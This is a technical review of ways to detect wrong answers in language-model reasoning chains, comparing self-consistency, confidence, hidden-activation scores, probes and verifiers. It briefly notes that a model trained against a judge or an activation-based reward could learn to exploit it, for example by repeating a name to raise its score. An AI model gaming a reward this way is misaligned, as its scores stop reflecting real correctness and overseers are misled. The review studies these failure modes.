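Agreement was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's experiments, with AUCs of about 0.85 to 0.90 over all five benchmarks. Its AUCs were lower on GPQA-Diamond, at 0.605 to 0.800. Althoubi also trained a formula that combined agreement with a probe, token entropy, answer log-probability, length and the number of hedging words. On the four benchmarks not used for training, the formula's average AUC was within 0.001 of that of agreement alone.

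Another way to combine signals is a weighted vote, in which confident chains count for more. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on every model and benchmark, 280 combinations in all, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and majority votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, so on average fewer than four answers changed per combination, far too few to detect a modest improvement. Stronger evidence that weighting helps little comes from MATH-500, the largest benchmark, where the average gain was only 0.15 percentage points.

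Projection energy would probably change the result of few votes too. When two of three chains end in "true" and one ends in "false", "false" wins only if that chain's weight exceeds the other two combined. With energies between 0.04 and 0.06, that can't happen unless one first enlarges the differences between them.

Agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

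They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, with the same number of correct answers for comparison. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
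| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Supervised probe on hidden activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy falls below chance on self-consistent errors because all the samples agree by definition, while the samples for some correct answers vary. The probe also gets worse, but it stays well above chance. This is the best evidence that hidden activations could help detect errors that agreement misses. But it comes from a supervised probe tested on short factual answers, so it may not apply to projection energy and reasoning chains.

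Self-consistent errors can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that students on a graduate course had drawn from three OpenAI models. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Part of the agreement came from a tendency to choose options in certain positions. Similarly, if a model tends to answer "true" when it can't solve a PrOntoQA problem, its samples would agree whether or not "true" was correct.

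Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Turning on reasoning mode raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond. It also reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong from 47% to 34%, so voting was needed less often.

On a true-or-false question, all wrong answers are the same, so a majority vote can't benefit from wrong answers being split. Adding samples improves the vote only if the model answers correctly more than half the time, and makes it worse if the model answers correctly less than half the time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that a vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond problems for Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2%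 to 36.9%, because a few problems gained a lot.

### Confidence

Averaging token entropy over a chain hides most of the uncertainty about the answer. Bahuguna's chains had 602 tokens on average, so the one token that gives the answer had almost no effect on the mean, which mostly measured how predictable the wording was. Mean projection energy has the same weakness because it gives every token equal weight. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) instead tracks how uncertainty changes through the chain. This profile predicted correctness well on mathematical and logical tasks, even though the curves for correct and incorrect chains overlapped.

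Looking only at the answer token creates another problem, because the chain has usually settled the answer by then. Bahuguna measured how much more probable the chosen option was than the next best one. Even among samples whose answer differed from the most common one for their question, the median gap was at least 20.4 in natural logarithms, which makes the chosen option roughly 700 million times as probable. Across questions, large gaps were 5.9 percentage points more common among correct samples than incorrect ones. Within questions, they were 1.4 points less common among correct samples, a difference that chance could easily produce.

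Althoubi's results suggest that high confidence in a settled answer can even be a sign that the answer is wrong. In the formula that combined six signals, the weight on the answer's log-probability for Qwen3-8B was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so with reasoning on, higher confidence pointed towards a wrong answer. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes. But each weight comes from a single fit and has no confidence interval. Each also applies with the other five signals held fixed, so a negative weight doesn't show that log-probability on its own would have an AUC below 0.5.

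A model's stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models gave an answer and a confidence rating, and later chose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". When four models answered without a reasoning mode, their verbal ratings predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option. The ratings predicted whether the model would give its answer to the user better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUC.

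Numerical ratings can also bunch together. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, so its ratings could barely be used to rank answers. But Kumaran points out that stated confidence is the only confidence measure available for many deployed models.

### The guessing ceiling

On a multiple-choice question, a model can be right by luck, and nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi works out how much this limits the AUC. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance that a guess is right. If the model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, then $a = K + (1-K)c$, so

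$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

Known answers make up $K/a$ of the correct ones, and a perfect score would rank all of these above every wrong answer. The other correct answers are lucky guesses, which outrank a wrong answer only half of the time. The highest possible AUC is therefore

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

Gemma-3-12B's agreement AUC on GPQA-Diamond was only 0.605, but its ceiling was 0.735. Its accuracy was 38.6% with four options, so this formula attributes 18% of its answers to knowledge and 53% of its correct answers to luck. None of the 16 agreement AUCs that Althoubi measured on multiple-choice benchmarks exceeded its ceiling.

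For Llama-3.1-8B on PrOntoQA, with $a = 0.706$ and $c = 0.5$, this is the limit of 0.79 calculated earlier. An AUC of 0.64 would then be about halfway between chance and that limit. However, the true limit is probably higher, for two reasons.

Some of the wrong chains may have run out of tokens before finishing, and a score can detect those even if it can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. If 42 of the 500 chains were unfinished, the same reasoning would give a ceiling of 0.89.

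The voting result also contradicts the assumption that, on any given question, the model is either always right or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. The majority of three such guesses is still right only half the time, so voting would have left accuracy at 70.6%, but it rose to 79.0%. Either voting discarded many unfinished chains, or the model tends to be right more often than wrong even on questions it sometimes gets wrong.

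The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how well agreement would predict correctness on PrOntoQA. Suppose one scores each greedy chain by how many of three additional samples reach the same answer, and all the samples finish. If the model always answers 41% of the questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, the AUC would be about 0.76. If every attempt at every question has an independent 70.6% chance of success, it would be about 0.84. Both are well above 0.64, although agreement needs four chains instead of one. The estimates would be too high if the model often repeats the same error, but then voting would have helped less than it did.

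### What could an internal score add?

Projection energy's clearest advantage is that it needs only one chain. It is also available while the model is still writing, whereas agreement and total length require finished chains.

A less certain advantage is that hidden activations might contain information that the text lacks. The model computes them from the prompt, the text so far and its weights, so they can't contain anything about a chain that these don't determine. But they may make some information much easier to extract, and they reflect the particular model's habits. For example, in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin's supervised probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.69 even among answers that all the other readable samples agreed with, although only 36 of these 1,855 answers were wrong.

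For projection energy to be worth using, it has to improve on the cheap checks, and beating chance isn't enough. One would fit a baseline that predicts correctness from length and confidence, add the energy, and measure both versions on new questions:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}(\text{length, confidence, energy}) - \mathrm{AUC}(\text{length, confidence}).$$

The score passes if the confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies above zero and the gain is large enough to matter. Before evaluating their probes, Subhnil and colleagues set a related rule that a probe would count as using information in the hidden activations only if its AUC beat the best baseline by at least 0.05. Their probe for final correctness did not meet this threshold.

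Supervised probes have had mixed results on tests of added value:

| Test | What the baseline contained | Gain in AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin, GSM8K | Length and token probabilities | 0.066 (0.021 to 0.112) |
| Kirin, 680 logic questions | The same, plus proof depth and prompt length | 0.106 (0.054 to 0.165) |
| Kirin, 599 new logic questions | The same, plus proof depth and prompt length | 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) |
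| Subhnil and colleagues, mathematics | Eleven features of the text | 0.034 to 0.041 (intervals exclude zero) |

All of these probes used most or all of the chain, so part of the gain may come from answers already stated in the text. Kirin's GSM8K test also had the faulty cutoff and token limit. On factual questions, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that hidden activations improved the accuracy of correctness predictions by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which is no more than the noise between test splits. It notes that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and that a model need not represent this relation. This may be less of a problem on PrOntoQA, because the prompt contains everything needed to determine the right answer.

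How much could projection energy add? Assume that the baseline and the energy both follow normal distributions, with the same spread for correct and incorrect chains. The possible gain then depends on the baseline's AUC and on how strongly the two scores correlate within each group of chains:

| Baseline AUC | Gain if uncorrelated | Gain at correlation 0.25 | Gain at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
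| 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| 0.70 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

If length and confidence together reached 0.70 on PrOntoQA, projection energy would add at most about 0.04, unless the scores were negatively correlated. The original 500 chains might not be enough to establish a gain that small, since the intervals in Kirin's tests extended about 0.05 to 0.06 on either side. If length and confidence reached only 0.60, projection energy could make a useful difference.

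Fitting the combined formula also requires chains labelled correct or incorrect, so the combined score would no longer be label-free. Putting the scores on the same scale and adding them with equal weights would avoid the need for labels, but the gain would usually be smaller.

The method also needs access to activations, which the providers of closed models generally don't share. One might get around this by running the closed model's text through an open model and using the open model's activations. Tan and colleagues tested a similar approach with supervised probes, but on text from an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen's self-consistent errors, a probe on its own activations had an AUC of 0.825. Probes on the activations of two models that only processed Qwen's answers reached 0.813 (Llama-3.2-3B) and 0.874 (Llama-3.1-70B). Nobody has tried this with projection energy, and it would work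 only if the provider shows the whole chain.

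## How does it compare with verifiers?

A verifier usually takes more compute than an internal score, but it can also provide more information about what went wrong. The reliability of the result depends on the kind of verifier.

### Four kinds of verifier

The following table runs from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Verifier | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Each step in a formal language | Valid or invalid, for each step | The formal version differs from what the chain meant |
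| Answer checker | Final answer and reference answer | Match or no match | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Process reward model | Question and chain, split into steps | A score for each step | Penalises a slip that the chain later corrects |
| Language model as judge | Question and answer, often with the chain | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | Accepts a convincing wrong answer |

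A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so its verdict on the formal proof is almost certainly correct. An answer checker only compares the final answer with a reference. If the reference is right, a matching answer is right too, but the reasoning may still be invalid. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests the reasoning separately by having a second model predict the answer from the question and the chain.

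Answer checkers also make mistakes. Subhnil and colleagues found that their checker marked "true" wrong when the reference answer was "yes". It also treated unparseable answers as wrong, and these accounted for nearly 3,000 of the 25,000 to 29,000 chains it marked incorrect for each model.

A process reward model is trained to score individual reasoning steps. According to *HSRM* (2026), recent ones for mathematics are often large language models themselves, so running them takes a substantial share of the total computation. Their training labels are also imperfect. Subhnil and colleagues point out that human annotators judge each step on its own, although correct chains can contain flawed steps, and that annotators can disagree about which step is wrong.

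A language model can judge answers without a reference answer, so it also works in fields such as law or biology, where simple rules can't compare answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (2026) warns that this requires a strong judge, and that a model trained to score well with the judge may learn to exploit its weaknesses. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to verify code, small models with 1.5 billion parameters and a short reasoning budget did worse than random guessing on inputs altered to mislead them.

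### Checking a PrOntoQA chain

PrOntoQA allows the strongest kind of check because its proofs are formal. Take the question about Mip again, with the premises "All flurps are red", "All red things are warm" and "Mip is a flurp". Suppose a model writes these five lines and answers "true":

| Line | In logic | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mip is a flurp. | `flurp(Mip)` | Yes, it is a premise |
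| 2. All flurps are red. | `![X]:(flurp(X) => red(X))` | Yes, it is a premise |
| 3. So Mip is red. | `red(Mip)` | Yes, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4. All warm things are red. | `![X]:(warm(X) => red(X))` | No |
| 5. So Mip is warm. | `warm(Mip)` | Yes, from line 3 and a premise |

The answer is right, so an answer checker accepts it. Saparov and He's program would mark line 4 as invalid because it reverses a premise.

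The chain seems to derive line 5 from line 4, which is a fallacy, because a red thing can be cold even if all warm things are red. But the program only tests whether a line is provable from what came before, and line 5 follows from line 3 and the original premise, which line 4 reversed. Saparov and He count a proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. If they allow skipped steps, this chain passes despite its invalid line. Under their strictest standard, it fails because it never states the premise it needs. They found invalid steps in some of the InstructGPT proofs they counted as correct.

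Mean projection energy reduces a chain to one number, such as 0.05, which can't show that the error is in line 4. Averaging each line separately wouldn't solve this, because lines also differ in energy for reasons unrelated to validity, such as whether they contain a name. Line 4 has the same words as the premise it reverses, so only word order and context could make its energy differ from the premise's.

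The checker's weak point is translating English into logic. It parses sentences with the simple grammar that generated the questions. This worked for Saparov and He because they put eight worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. Fang and colleagues only asked for step-by-step reasoning, so their chains are less uniform. One puts two premises and a conclusion into a single sentence that starts with "Since". Another includes "we cannot conclude anything about Polly", a claim about what is provable, which the grammar can't express. The checker marks any step it can't parse as incorrect, so it would raise false alarms on chains like these.

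A language model could do the translation instead, as GPT-5 did when Fang and colleagues needed symbolic versions of the ProofWriter proofs. But if the translator rewrote line 4 as "All red things are warm", it would remove the chain's only error, and the checker would approve a proof that differs from the original chain.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) avoids free translation by fine-tuning the model to write in a fixed format. Parsing rules then extract each claim, and a program checks it against rules or a solver. This method requires control over how the model writes, whereas projection energy can be computed for any chain.

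### CLUE: hidden activations against a judge

The closest evidence on how hidden activations compare with a judge comes from Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*. Their method takes the activations just before the reasoning starts and at its end, and subtracts one from the other at every layer:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = h_{\text{end}}^{(\ell)} - h_{\text{start}}^{(\ell)}.$$

They averaged these differences over 10,000 correct chains, and separately over 10,000 incorrect ones. If $c^{(\ell)}$ is one of the two averages, the distance of a new chain from it is

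$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|\Delta^{(\ell)} - c^{(\ell)}\big\|.$$

CLUE classifies the chain as correct if it is closer to the average for correct chains than for incorrect ones. Unlike projection energy, it uses the direction of the activations, and the subtraction removes some of the prompt's effect on them. Liang and colleagues call the method training-free, but it needs 20,000 labelled chains.

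The CLUE paper tested its method on two reasoning models, which wrote 64 solutions to each problem in the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. The judge was GPT-4o, which did better when it saw only the text after the reasoning, so the table uses those results. The AUCs are calculated from the published rates. For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUC is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected.

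| Solutions | Accuracy of always guessing the more common label | CLUE accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | CLUE AUC | GPT-4o AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, 2024 | 55.0% | 80.9% | 58.6% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 1.5B model, 2025 | 65.0% | 85.2% | 59.2% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 4B model, 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 80.1% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 4B model, 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% | 73.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 |

CLUE is far ahead of GPT-4o on the smaller model. On the larger model's 2024 solutions, both methods barely beat labeling every solution correct. GPT-4o has the higher AUC there because it rejected 63.1% of the wrong solutions, compared with 51.3% for CLUE. Each edition has only 30 problems, and solutions to the same problem are far from independent, so small differences in this table mean little.

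GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and current models are much better at mathematics, so CLUE's lead over it may not extend to them. A more recent comparison, *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), tested a general-purpose reader of hidden activations against probes, reward models and language models. In predicting correctness, the reader came within 0.031 AUC of the best specialised method.

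The 2025 paper on CLUE has no length-only baseline. This is a serious gap, because CLUE's AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 are no better overall than those Althoubi got from length alone when testing other models on mathematics. However, CLUE's underlying distances would probably score somewhat better than its yes-or-no verdicts.

Problem difficulty can't fully explain CLUE's performance, since CLUE can also choose among solutions to the same problem. With the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, the solution closest to the "correct" average was right for 20 of the 30 problems, compared with 17 for a majority vote among all 64 solutions. In the other eight combinations of model and test, this choice beat the vote three times, tied twice and lost three times. A vote among CLUE's 16 top-ranked solutions did better, never losing to the full vote in the nine combinations. But wrong solutions to a problem may also be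 longer than right ones, so these results don't rule out length as an explanation.

Outside mathematics, CLUE classified 60.4% of the 1.5B model's solutions correctly, while GPT-4o classified 54.0% correctly. The paper lists 1,263 and 2,737 solutions for this test. If these are the counts of correct and incorrect solutions, always guessing "incorrect" would have been right 68% of the time.

The 2026 conference version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, makes a more cautious claim. The earlier abstract described correctness as a "geometrically separable signature", while the new one reports "measurable geometric differences" between correct and incorrect solutions.

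Liang and colleagues also found that the method worked poorly on two models trained to imitate worked solutions, and better on models trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest that imitation teaches a model little about what wrong reasoning looks like. A different verifier has done well on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, even though that model predates the recent wave of reinforcement learning on checked answers.

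### Small verifiers trained on hidden activations

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) trained that verifier, LiLaVe, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. LiLaVe uses 80 activations from each answer, taken from the last 16 tokens at five layers. A set of small decision trees predicts correctness from each activation, and LiLaVe averages the 80 predictions.

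They compared it with two outcome reward models, which score a complete answer. Both are themselves versions of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on solutions written by other models (Mistral and DeepSeekMath). These are the AUCs:

| Questions | LiLaVe | Reward model (Mistral data) | Reward model (DeepSeekMath data) | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
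| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

LiLaVe performs about as well as verifiers that use a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model to read each answer. It needed only about 5,000 labelled answers per benchmark, while each reward model was trained on more than 250,000 examples. However, LiLaVe had the advantage of training on Llama's own answers to similar questions. Piotrowski and colleagues don't report how well answer length alone predicts correctness in this comparison. Their AUCs also compare answers to different questions, so differences in difficulty may have raised the scores.

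LiLaVe's AUCs are all well above the 0.64 for projection energy, but part of the gap could come from how the models generated their answers. In a separate test on GSM8K, simpler versions of LiLaVe reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79 on greedy answers and 0.87 to 0.91 on answers sampled with a lot of randomness. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that more randomness produces errors that are easier to detect. Fang and colleagues scored only greedy chains, which may be the harder case.

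LiLaVe, like projection energy, gives one score per answer. *HSRM* is closer to a process reward model because it takes the activations at the end of each reasoning step. It has two million parameters, about 4,000 times fewer than an eight-billion-parameter verifier.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A low score would be more useful if the activations also showed where the chain failed. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on the wrong mathematics chains that they had continued from different points. They defined the failing step as the first one after which the success rate of the continuations never rose above 10%. This may not be the first invalid step, because the model can correct an earlier mistake.

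In ten training runs, a probe trained on the activations of complete chains to find the failing step never beat a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the chain. On 2,289 chains from a model with four billion parameters, the probe came within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one training setup but gave no clear gain in another. Even a guess within two steps is imprecise, since each step had at least 400 tokens.

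Subhnil and colleagues also tried an untrained score, the distance between a step's activations and those of correct chains for the same problem. It picked out the failing step with an AUC of 0.55, worse than the 0.63 to 0.69 achieved using the step's position in the chain. This is the closest available evidence on whether a simple geometric score, such as each step's projection energy, could locate an error, and it isn't encouraging.

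Better probes may still succeed. The labels depend on only a few continuations per point, so they are noisy. An indexing error also gave the probes activations from slightly earlier tokens than intended, and in about half of the chains the activation for the final step came from an earlier step.

The alternative is to search for the failing step by generating continuations from points along the chain. A simulated search tested an average of 6.6 points per chain and came within two steps of the failing step in 80.4% of cases. At four to eight continuations per point, this requires about 26 to 53 extra partial chains for each chain searched. The 80.4% figure is inflated because the search used the same continuations that had defined the failing step.

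### Deciding which chains to check

An internal score could be used alongside a verifier, to choose which chains get a check that takes more computation. Piotrowski and colleagues used LiLaVe similarly, to decide which answers the model should try to correct. When they asked the model to correct every answer, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model changed many correct answers to wrong ones. Asking only when LiLaVe's score was low raised accuracy on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. They also saved computation by sampling more answers for a majority vote only when the first answer had a low score. The best threshold for self-correction ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across datasets, so choosing one requires labelled examples.

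*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the same idea within a chain. It found that when reasoning models recheck their own work, the vast majority of rechecks only confirm what they already had. Before each recheck, its method looks up how similar ones turned out and skips the recheck if it seems unnecessary. Furuya and Tanimura mention another system, STEP, which scores partial chains and abandons the unpromising ones.

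A simple program can derive PrOntoQA answers from the premises with almost no compute, so there is little reason to limit checks. But suppose, for illustration, that each check requires an expert and costs $1, and that the budget for the 500 test chains is $100. The estimates below assume, as before, that scores are normally distributed with equal variance. They also assume that every chain ends in an answer, so a rejected "true" becomes "false" and vice versa. The fallible judge has GPT-4o's error rates on the 4B model's AIME 2024 solutions. It catches 63.1% of wrong answers and rejects 15.7% of right ones, regardless of their energy.

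| Chains checked | Cost | Wrong answers among them | Net gain in right answers, perfect check | Net gain, fallible judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | $100 | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| 100 with the lowest projection energy (AUC 0.644) | $100 | 46 | 46 | 20 |
| 100 with the lowest score (AUC 0.85) | $100 | 74 | 74 | 43 |
| All 500 | $500 | 147 | 147 | 37 |

Even a weak score helps in choosing which chains to check. With a perfect check, accuracy would rise from 70.6% to about 80%, compared with 76% if the chains were chosen at random. The relative benefit is larger with a fallible judge, because it is given fewer right answers that it could wrongly reject. With that judge and the better score, checking 100 chains would yield more right answers than checking all 500.

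Checking chains in order of projection energy helps less when the goal is to find most of the errors. Finding half of the wrong answers would take about 180 checks, compared with 250 in random order. Finding 90% would take about 406 instead of 450.

Some of this benefit may be illusory, because it takes no score to notice that a chain has no final answer. If 42 of the wrong chains were unfinished and accounted for the whole AUC of 0.644, the energy would be useless for choosing which finished chains to check. One could pick out those 42 without the energy, and then 100 checks chosen at random among the rest would find about 23 more wrong answers, for a total of 65.

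A high score doesn't make a check unnecessary either. If the expert checked the 100 chains with the lowest energy, about 101 of the remaining 400 would still be wrong. Some kinds of error may also be especially likely to go undetected. Subhnil and colleagues tested a supervised probe on a model with eight billion parameters. Of the chains that became unrecoverable partway through, the probe rated 81% as probably correct.

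*Silence the Judge* (2026) replaces the judge with a training reward based on how the hidden activations of a model's solutions cluster. This takes much less time than asking a language model to judge each solution. Projection energy would be a risky reward because a model might learn to raise it by repeating Polly's name.
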